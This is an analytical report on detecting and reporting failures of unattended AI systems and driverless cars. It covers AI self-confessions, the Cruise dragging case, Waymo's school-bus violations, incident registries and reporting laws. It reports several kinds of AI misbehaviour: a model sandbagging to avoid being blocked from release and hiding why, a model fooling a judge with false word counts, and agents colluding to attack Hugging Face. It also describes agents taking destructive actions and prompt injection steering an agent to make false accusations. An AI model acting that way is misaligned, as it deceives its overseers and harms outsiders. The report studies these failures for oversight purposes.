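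OpenAI gives no matching average for false admissions. The closest evidence comes from a follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which used a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, it mostly said so or did not raise the matter, both before and after training. Training had more effect when the model had misbehaved, making it more likely to state plainly that it had failed an objective instead of claiming to be unsure.

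After training, results got worse on one test, which tested for sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. In this case, the model did so because it had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. It often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not give the reason. An investigator who received such a report would know about the errors but might attribute them to incompetence.

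In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after a sentence that did not have twelve words, and the judge's accuracy on the answers fell. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more honest during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

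Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing the odds. If a false denial has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, the model still does better to confess when a true confession convinces the judge more than 50% of the time. It usually should, because a model that cheated can say exactly how, and checking a specific confession is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault.

That argument covers cases with an obvious fault to confess. In the LessWrong forum discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critic accepts that the argument probably holds today but doubts it will for long. A model that can predict which false statements will go undetected could report that all is well, or confess to something trivial. Checking such a report is as hard as checking the original answer. The objection seems logically right to me, and the word-count experiment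 doesn't answer it, because a miscount is easy to verify once someone points it out.

OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with limited computation and data. A confession also covers only the model's last answer, but the mistake that ruins an unattended run may have happened hundreds of steps earlier.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman about 20 feet along a San Francisco street. The fullest account is in documents that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. They contain an investigation of the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reports that the car had no passengers and that nobody was supervising it remotely in real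 time.

The woman was crossing against the signal when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The software used its latest tracking data on nearby objects to work out which part of the car had been in the collision. By then, the lidar sensors had almost no view of the woman apart from a raised leg that pointed towards the next lane. The software placed her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact.

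The software treated the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in that lane, but an error in its map led the software to reject the spot. After standing still for less than a tenth of a second, the car drove on with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

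Any report based on the classification that caused the dragging would also have been wrong, describing a side impact and a routine pull-over. Staff preparing to brief regulators the next morning drafted a similar explanation, that remote assistance had classed the crash as a minor collision, for which the car was designed to pull over. Within seconds of the impact, the car had automatically sent remote staff a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging.

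However, the car's error does not explain why the company's written report left out the dragging, because many people at Cruise knew about it by then. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director worked out from the car's technical data that it had moved with the woman beneath it, and posted this in a channel with 77 employees. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where the dragging was discussed.

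At 10:30 a.m. Cruise briefed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. Staff tried to play a video of the whole crash, but it cut out before the dragging, and nobody described the missing part. They sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later, Cruise filed the written report that NHTSA's crash-reporting order required within a day. The form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative omitted everything after the car's first stop.

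A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the report. He sent it for approval to several people, including a deputy general counsel who, according to notes from that morning, considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly". Nobody discussed adding the dragging to the report. For the ten-day update, the paralegal asked colleagues for any news of the incident, particularly the woman's condition. One replied "Unfortunately no", referring to her condition, and the paralegal filed an update stating that nothing had changed. The dragging first appeared in a report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed to include it.

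The consequences were heavy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the company recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, according to Newsday. Three financial penalties followed, for a total of about $2.1 million:

| Authority | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | Withholding information for 15 days, at $7,500 a day |
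| NHTSA | $1,500,000 | Incomplete one-day and ten-day reports |
| Federal prosecutors | $500,000 | Providing a false record to NHTSA |

The commission imposed the maximum available penalty (Claims Journal, 2024). Its earlier order had also required Cruise to answer for misleading public comments (CPUC). NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 also required Cruise to report regularly on its operations, software updates and traffic violations for at least two years. Cruise reviewed its past crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

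Accounts differ on whether Cruise intended to mislead regulators. Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed Cruise's staff but not the regulators, did not find that anyone had set out to mislead the regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It did so under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. NHTSA already had the full video when the first written report arrived, so the omission did not conceal the dragging from the agency. But anyone relying on the written reports would not have learned of the dragging for a month.

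### What self-reports miss

A system can only report failures it recognises, and Cruise's software had not recognised that a woman was under the car. OpenAI found the same limit in its confession tests, where almost all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore work better for shortcuts a model knows it took than for ordinary errors. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer every question on a confession form honestly and still not mention a problem the form doesn't cover.

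Self-reports also add less to other methods if they catch the same failures. In the example from the start of this report, log review found 40% of failures. Suppose the system reports 50%. If the two methods are independent, the operator learns of 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. If the system also reports every failure found in the logs, the operator learns of only 50%. The figure could reach 90% if the system reported only failures that log review missed, but both methods are likely to miss failures in confusing situations.

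One remedy is to send measurements along with the system's interpretation of them. Cruise's software was wrong about the impact, but an engineer inferred the dragging from its data on the car's movement a few hours later. A crash notice that included the distance travelled after impact and the wheel-speed mismatch would have given remote staff a reason to look under the car, however the software had labelled the crash.

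Another option is to have a second system write the report. It may not make the same mistake as the first, especially if it examines different evidence, as external monitors can. But it cannot access what went on inside the first system. Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can still draw on the internal computations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down, though they have not yet measured how much this helps. In their early comparisons, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the model's reasoning text, but it sometimes did better. Many of those tests asked whether a hint had influenced the model, which is not what confessions are for, so the results are limited evidence of which method works better. An operator with enough resources should use both self-reports and a second system.

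Separating the rewards in training does not remove every penalty for honesty. If a developer later compares two versions of a model and releases the one with fewer confessed failures, it may be choosing a version that reports fewer of its failures rather than the better version. The developer can avoid this by judging both versions on failures it has established independently, and using confessions only to find more of them.

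### Who should receive a self-report

An unattended system often has no user to tell about a failure, so the obvious recipient is the operator, which can stop the system and repair the damage. But the report can still be delayed within the operator's organization. Koopman concludes that Cruise's remote-assistance contractors seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while the company's crisis team had to work it out early the next morning. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system didn't notify staff until 6:28, after all the car's other data had uploaded. Self-reports of serious failures need to go to a named person with the authority to act, without waiting for the rest of the data.

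The developer is a useful second recipient, because it can spot a fault that affects many operators. But an operator may not want to share its customers' data, and a confession about a botched bank transfer could contain all the details of the transfer. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts on reporting security incidents that involve agents. Some warned about such leaks and about attacks on the reporting system itself.

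An operator may have reasons to withhold a system's self-reports, which is the argument for sending them directly to a regulator or another outsider. Cruise's communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately, hours after senior colleagues had learned that it had not. A system that notified NHTSA automatically would not have depended on those colleagues' judgement.

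The main objection to having AI systems report their own failures to outsiders is that too many of the reports would be false. The agents in *CodeActionBench* reported about 40% of their failures and falsely reported failure in up to 4.8% of successful attempts. If one run in 100 failed, 10,000 runs at those rates would produce about 40 true reports and up to about 475 false ones. An operator can check a doubtful report against its own logs, but a regulator would have to request those logs each time. A false report to the police or a customer could also harm someone before anybody checked it.

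Attackers could cause some false alarms deliberately. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how attackers can hide instructions in the web pages and documents that an agent reads. An agent with permission to contact the authorities might follow such an instruction and accuse an innocent company. An agent could also mistake a test for reality and report a fictional crime to the real police. One of Anthropic's models made the opposite mistake and took real systems for a simulation.

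These problems are much smaller for automatic signals with a narrow trigger and a fixed format. Since 2018, new car models in the European Union have had to include eCall, which phones the emergency services when sensors detect a serious crash. It transmits a few set facts, such as the car's location, and a human operator handles the call. A driverless car could similarly notify a regulator of a collision without assessing fault or choosing whom to contact.

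When a system admits a failure, it would be reasonable to send the admission to the operator's incident staff and store a copy that the operator cannot alter or delete. An outside auditor could then compare the stored admissions with the failures that the operator reported. This would keep unverified admissions from the public while making it risky for an operator to ignore a true one. The copy should include enough context to check the admission. For security incidents, Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, and which other agents it delegated work to.

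## Failures found by outsiders

Log reviews and self-reports let the operator decide what anyone else learns. Some failures become public without the operator's help, because a bystander filmed them, a public camera recorded them or another organisation suffered the damage. In the best-documented case, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

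### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm (a folding sign on the side of the bus) is out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta with no safety operator aboard stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while children were getting off. The local television station WXIA-TV broadcast video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to Michigan Public (2025).

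NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, 25 days after the incident. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and nothing from the manufacturer. The agency still thought earlier incidents were highly likely, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

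The Atlanta case prompted the Austin Independent School District in Texas to review its own footage. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass illegally. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district still records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. From the first day of school, 19 August, to 14 November, the cameras recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars.

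The district would probably not have known without the cameras. Its assistant police chief told FOX 7 Austin for *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that bus drivers had not reported anything about Waymo. Waymo's cars accounted for about 1.5 of the roughly 190 passes a week (7,000 over a 36-week school year), and a driver watching children cross has little reason to note who owns one of the cars.

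Waymo was following the problem from the inside over the same weeks:

| Date | Outside Waymo | Inside Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car passes a bus in Atlanta | Date of the first known pass caused by the fault |
| October | NHTSA opens its investigation | Engineers find the cause, and a committee approves a fix |
| 5–17 November | Austin's cameras record more passes | Waymo updates its cars in stages |
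| 20 November | Austin demands that Waymo stop driving during school bus hours | Waymo declines |
| 2–10 December | NHTSA sends detailed questions | Waymo decides on a recall and files it |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Austin reports two more passes | A remote assistant's error contributes to the first |

The inside column comes mostly from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's field monitoring identified the first known pass, which did not lead to a citation. It may have been the Atlanta incident, which happened on the same day, but the recall report does not give a location. In October, engineers analysing a rise in such passes found the cause. A software release that reached most cars in mid-September had changed how the cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's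 way and drove on to clear the road.

So Waymo knew about the fault before the district's November letter, and possibly before NHTSA opened its investigation. It is less clear whether Waymo would have investigated as quickly on its own. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that, under a city ordinance, violation notices are mailed to a car's registered owner. Waymo was therefore also getting information from the cameras. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 came from Austin, that count leaves out seven of the district's 19 violations. Some of the missing violations may have had another cause or happened before the faulty release was in wide use.

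Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault, and the crash-reporting order covers only crashes. When a Waymo car did strike a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). In its later investigation, the agency asked how Waymo had first learned of each relevant incident, and how many bystander complaints and school district citations it had received. The public text of Waymo's response contains the questions but not the answers.

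### Whether the fix worked

Waymo believed its update made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district, Austin ISD, disagreed in its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), pointing out that five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo's assurance on 5 November that updates were in place.

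Those five passes are limited evidence because the cars involved may not have had the new software. Waymo was still updating cars until 17 November, and the last of the 19 passes was on 14 November. The later passes are stronger evidence. The district told Reuters of another on 1 December, in a story that the AI Incident Database carries. Early that month the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed. By mid-January the total was 24.

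The district's cameras recorded 19 passes in the twelve and a half weeks to 14 November, or 1.5 a week. They recorded five in the next two months, or about 0.6 a week (about 0.75 excluding two weeks of Christmas holidays). The update probably reduced the problem without ending it, although the numbers are small and Waymo may have changed how much it drove near schools.

One of the later passes had a different cause, a mistake by a human remote assistant. On 12 January an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes the incident. Any log review that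 relied on the assistant's answer would have treated the pass as correct driving, but the cameras on the bus provided evidence that did not depend on Waymo's staff or software.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus during that stop, so human drivers do this too. Testing Waymo's claim that its cars do better would require knowing how often its cars and everyone else's meet a stopped bus, as well as how often they pass one.

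On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to investigate whether a recall had fixed the defect. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the recall's software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA wrote of "a large number of reported incidents", but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is hidden from the public.

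Without the total and the dates, we can learn little from "most" about whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly number would have fallen from about 2.2 to 1. In its defence, Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). But a citation requires a camera or a police officer, so in a district without bus cameras a Waymo car could illegally pass many school buses without getting one.

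### School zones and emergency scenes

On 23 September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with three links to social media videos as evidence. Sixteen days later, NHTSA opened a review of an estimated 1,000 cars to decide whether to grant the petition. The opening document, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists no crashes and no reports from Tesla.

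Three clips cannot establish how often the cars speed, and the allegation remains unproven. If Tesla keeps records of each car's speed and position, it could check the allegation far more easily than the petitioner could, but it would need the correct speed limits. If the software's map lacked a school zone, a car that ignored the school zone sign would appear in the records to be keeping to the ordinary limit, even though a parent on the pavement could see the sign.

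Emergency crews notice when a driverless car is in their way because they have to deal with it on the spot. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and firefighters. Some had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. The agency wanted solutions by the end of the month but specified no penalties (Popa, 2026, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*).

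Morrison's letter is of limited use as a record because NHTSA identified no incidents and did not name the companies that received it. Outsiders cannot tell from it how long the agency had known about the incidents, or whether the operators knew first. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) cites one possible example from local media in Texas. In late May, about six weeks before the letter, a Waymo car in Dallas partially blocked a route that fire engines were using to reach a burning apartment building.

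An operator's log may make a failure look like good behaviour. Designers usually want a driverless car to stop when it cannot interpret a scene, so a stop that blocks a fire engine can look like a safe stop in the log. The people most affected are also badly placed to complain, since a patient whose ambulance arrives two minutes late may never learn that a driverless car delayed it.

Most of the school bus, school zone and emergency cases are traffic violations or obstructions that involved no collision, so an operator can comply fully with the crash-reporting order without telling NHTSA about them.

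### Software failures that reach other people

Outsiders have no easy way to identify a software agent and rarely see what it does. They still notice some failures, usually because they come across the results. The incidents below come from the 695 that Wang and colleagues studied, which include simpler assistants and chatbots as well as agents.

| What the AI system did | Who noticed |
|---|---|
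| Amazon's Alexa sent a couple's private conversation to one of the husband's employees | The employee, who told the couple |
| An Alexa device played music at full volume at 2 a.m. while its German owner was away | Neighbours, who called the police |
| A bot built on GPT-3 answered questions on Reddit for about a week | An engineer, after ordinary users had upvoted its comments |
| AI tools put invented references into a Deloitte report for the Australian government | An academic outside the firm, after publication |

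Other victims have almost no chance of noticing the failure. In another of these incidents, an agent exploring a booking system removed a stranger from a waiting list and then could not restore the person's place. The stranger had no connection with the agent or its user, and would probably assume that the list was moving slowly.

AI failures can affect outside organisations too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reasoning, and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the test. A victim can detect an intrusion from its own server records, but would probably need the operator's records to learn that hundreds of agents had cooperated, and why.

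California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Lawsuits are slow, but they can force a company to hand over internal records that outsiders would otherwise never see.

Not every victim detects an intrusion, as Anthropic learned from the two victims it reached after searching its own tests. The Hugging Face case had prompted that search, much as the Atlanta video prompted the one in Austin. In both, a public case led another organisation to search records it already had, which is a good reason to publish even isolated incidents.

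Failures that involve several organisations' agents may be harder still to detect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. Each organisation may also have records of only its own part of the exchange, and each part could look normal.

### Which failures outsiders see

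The main advantage of outside detection is that it does not depend on the operator's candour. Austin's school district kept publishing its count of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses after Waymo had announced a fix. Waymo could not stop the district, which had no commercial reason to play the problem down. Because the district had its own recordings, the two sides agreed that the passes had happened and argued only about what they meant.

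Outsiders mostly notice visible, dramatic failures, and only where they happen to be present. This can distort the public picture of AI failures. Suppose 100 of 1,000 failures are conspicuous and 900 are quiet, and outsiders expose 30% of the conspicuous ones but only 1% of the quiet ones. The public then hears of 30 conspicuous failures and nine quiet ones, so conspicuous failures make up 77% of known cases but only 10% of all failures.

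Location also affects how many violations are found. Austin's schools documented 19 by Waymo's cars, and Atlanta's documented six. The difference could come from the number of cars, the number of buses or how thoroughly each district looked, so it does not show that the cars are three times as dangerous in Austin.

Footage from fixed cameras is much better evidence than clips that people choose to share, because bystanders post unusual events and not the hundreds of times a car stopped correctly. Austin's cameras cover every bus in the district. If the district also counted how often Waymo cars met a stopped bus, it could calculate a failure rate without the company's help.

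### How incident registries fill up

Several public registries collect AI incidents, and most depend on press coverage. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository link their entries to media reports, while the OECD's monitor groups news articles automatically. The school bus case is in both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. The OECD entry, *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), includes an article from a Chinese news site. Much of the coverage goes back to one Atlanta video and the cameras on Austin's buses, so these entries may not be independent confirmation.

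Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records from AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database. They searched for agents by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and checked the remaining 950 candidates against their sources, which left 695 incidents. In a random sample of 280 records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, all 2,775 such records would contain about 230 missed incidents.

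The two repositories also overlap little. Wang and colleagues examined 20 incidents with "agent" in the title from one and 16 from the other, and found only six in both. Since both repositories look for the same kind of event, each is probably missing many incidents that reached the press, as well as all those that never did.

In 65% of the 695 incidents, a user was involved at each step of the system's work. This could be because more autonomous systems are rarer or fail less often, or because failures seldom become public when no user is present.

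Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and researchers' own disclosures. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records from 2022 to September 2026. Every record needs a source they could retrieve and a sentence quoted from it, and they set aside another 52 leads that lacked such a source. Members of the public can submit incidents through Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* page, but they must also supply a source, so someone who only suspects that an agent lost their booking cannot submit a report.

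The registry separates *realised harm*, in which a real party suffered consequences, from demonstrations that harm was possible. Its records came to light in four ways:

| How the event surfaced | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Real attack or attempted attack | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability disclosed to the vendor or public | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

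More than half of the records (285 of 487) are vulnerabilities or demonstrations, almost none of which hurt anyone. Security researchers publish these findings as part of their work, but an operator whose agent quietly corrupted some invoices has no comparable reason to publish.

### Why the counts are not rates

In 336 of the registry's records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. This share depends heavily on who publishes, so it can't be taken as the share of all agent failures that cause harm. One security researcher's website was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and leaving those out raises the share to 31%. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

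The comparison most relevant to unattended operation is between fully autonomous systems and assistants. Autonomous systems may well be more dangerous, but these records are not enough to show it. Harm occurred in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, but 76 of the 83 assistant records were disclosed vulnerabilities or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous systems. Among attacks and failures in real use, harm followed in 30 of 33 cases for autonomous systems and six of seven for assistants, which is no clear difference with numbers this small.

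A public count combines three quantities:

public count = exposure × failure rate × share of failures that become public

A registry provides only a count of public incidents, which can't show how often an agent fails. Suppose one agent completes 10 million runs and fails once in 10,000, while another completes one million and fails once in 1,000. Each fails 1,000 times. If 2% of the first agent's failures and 0.5% of the second's become public, the registry will list 20 incidents for the first and five for the second. The second agent will appear four times as safe, although it fails ten times as often per run.

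The same problem affects trends, since a rising count may mean that agents are failing more often, that people are using them more, or that journalists have become more interested. The Agent Incident Registry also gives an event one record whether it has one victim or thousands, so its counts don't reflect the size of incidents. Kumar and colleagues say their data cannot support estimates of failure rates or comparisons between vendors. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the registry collects.

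Wang and colleagues classified 152 of their 695 incidents as failures that nobody noticed before they affected later actions or other people. Somebody eventually noticed all 152, or they would not have been in a repository, so the category does not include failures that were never detected.

Registries are more useful for learning what kinds of failure occur. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a widely used set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every InjecAgent test involves an attacker. Their registry has 92 failures with no attacker, including cases where agents ran destructive commands or published material nobody had asked them to publish. Developers can see from this that they should test for such failures, even without knowing how common they are.

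## Legal duties to monitor and report

Public registries contain few of the failures that only an operator's own records would show. A law can force operators to disclose these failures, but most incident-reporting laws cover only incidents an organisation already knows about. They impose a *duty to report*, which starts when the organisation has *notice* of an incident, meaning it has received information about it. The US crash-reporting order, for example, counts its deadlines from when a company receives notice of a crash. A *duty to look*, by contrast, requires an organisation to search for incidents, for instance by keeping and reviewing logs.

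An operator with a duty to report failures but no duty to monitor for them may never learn of a failure that nobody saw, and so may have nothing to report. The difference between the two duties may not matter much when a witness can notify the operator.

### Why a duty to report can reward not looking

A duty to report failures, without a duty to monitor for them, can give an operator a financial reason not to look. Suppose an operator could spend $200,000 a year reviewing its logs and would find 40 reportable failures, each of which would cost it $50,000 in investigation, compensation and lost business once reported. The total cost would be $200,000 + 40 × $50,000, or $2.2 million. The operator could legally avoid all of it by not reviewing the logs, because it would then have no notice of the failures.

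These figures are invented, and real operators have other reasons to look for faults. A fault found early is usually cheaper to fix, and customers may leave a company whose agents keep making mistakes. But a duty to report without a duty to monitor still makes looking for faults more expensive.

One remedy is to hold an organisation responsible for what it would have known if it had taken reasonable care, which lawyers call *constructive knowledge*. Under US product-safety rules, a manufacturer must report a dangerous defect within 24 hours of obtaining information about it, and the regulator treats the company as knowing what it would have learned by exercising due care. Under a similar rule, an operator could not plead ignorance of alerts it had left unread.

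Under a constructive knowledge standard, a regulator can't show that an operator should have found a failure until somebody finds it. If outsiders expose 10% of the 40 failures, an operator that doesn't look can expect fines for four. Assuming that an operator that looks and reports pays no fines, looking is cheaper once the fine exceeds $550,000 per failure ($2.2 million / 4). If outsiders expose only 1%, the fine has to exceed $5.5 million. The standard is therefore weakest for the failures that outsiders are least likely to discover. A duty to look avoids this problem because an inspector doesn't need to find a failure to check whether an operator keeps and reviews its logs.

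### What the main laws require

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on *providers*, which develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and *deployers*, which use it and roughly correspond to the operators described so far. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover *frontier developers*, which train the models that require the most computing power. The British and UN rules apply to vehicles.

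| Law | Who must report | What starts the deadline | Deadline | Penalties | Must anyone look? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, with deployers informing them | Becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days (10 for a death, 2 for some large-scale incidents) | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, or national penalties | Yes, both providers and deployers |
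| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of the models | Not a fixed event | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Partly, since they must keep track of incidents |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days (24 hours if lives are at imminent risk) | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Only as far as a large developer's own safety plan requires |
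| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Determining that an incident occurred, as the governor described it | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Mainly through the developer's own safety plan |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Licensed operators and the companies responsible for the self-driving system | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Fines, and prison for some false or withheld safety information | Yes, during journeys |
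| UN Regulation No. 157 | Manufacturers of approved lane-keeping systems | A critical incident | No fixed number of days | Possible loss of approval | Yes |

The EU AI Act's strongest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, those used in listed areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, or as safety components in certain products. *Article 72* requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, in proportion to its risks. Under *Article 26*, deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

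Neither article sets a minimum detection rate. A provider might comply with a monitor like the food-ordering company's AI judge, which found two of nine recurring problems, unless a regulator decided that this was too weak for the risks. The deployer's duty depends on the provider's instructions, so the deployer has to do little monitoring if the instructions say little about it. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act's logging rules do not specify any fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegated work. They also warn that the six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually.

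Under *Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due at most 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident, and the provider may submit an incomplete report first. A deployer that has "identified" a serious incident must tell the provider immediately. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the Commission's draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. All of these time limits start only after someone has noticed the incident.

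A provider that knows of an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives modifying log files and disabling monitoring tools as examples of such changes. This rule protects the evidence of known incidents, but if nobody has noticed an incident, a deployer can usually delete the logs after six months.

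The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to delay the requirements for high-risk systems, including the rules on logging and deployers' monitoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products. White & Case interprets the delay as limited to the chapter on high-risk requirements in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter. On that reading, providers have formally had duties to monitor and report since 2 August 2026.

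These duties probably have little effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system are in the delayed chapter. The amended Act also exempts systems that reach the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A high-risk agent sold today could run for years without its provider having to report to anyone. Developers update agents often, so many agents may lose the exemption, but only if an update counts as a significant design change.

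If one company makes both the agent and the model behind it, the EU's AI Office will usually supervise the agent and receive incident reports about it. The Office can inspect the company, demand access to its systems and order it to retain data, even before opening a formal investigation. These powers may be more useful than the fines for failures that no user witnesses, because the Office can use them without waiting for a report.

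Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. Under the amended *Article 113*, this duty applies from 2 August 2025 and the fines for breaking it apply from 2 August 2026. A voluntary code of practice suggests that providers look for incidents in sources such as news reports and incident databases, which mostly contain failures that somebody has already noticed.

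**California.** SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of "discovering" it, so the deadline doesn't start until the developer finds the incident. An analysis by the California State Assembly summarised the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. That rule would have been much stronger, because a developer that found an incident after three weeks would already be late, which would give it a reason to look early.

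The law also covers only extreme events. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists among them a catastrophic risk that materialises and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The Assembly's analysis describes a catastrophic risk as one that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a plan that covers how they identify critical incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. In effect, they must look for incidents but can largely decide how thoroughly to do so.

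**New York.** The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, or after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments, and described the deadline as 72 hours from "determining" that an incident occurred. If an engineer sees a suspicious log and nobody investigates, the engineer's discovery could start the deadline under the first wording, but under the second the company could argue that it had not yet determined that an incident occurred. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

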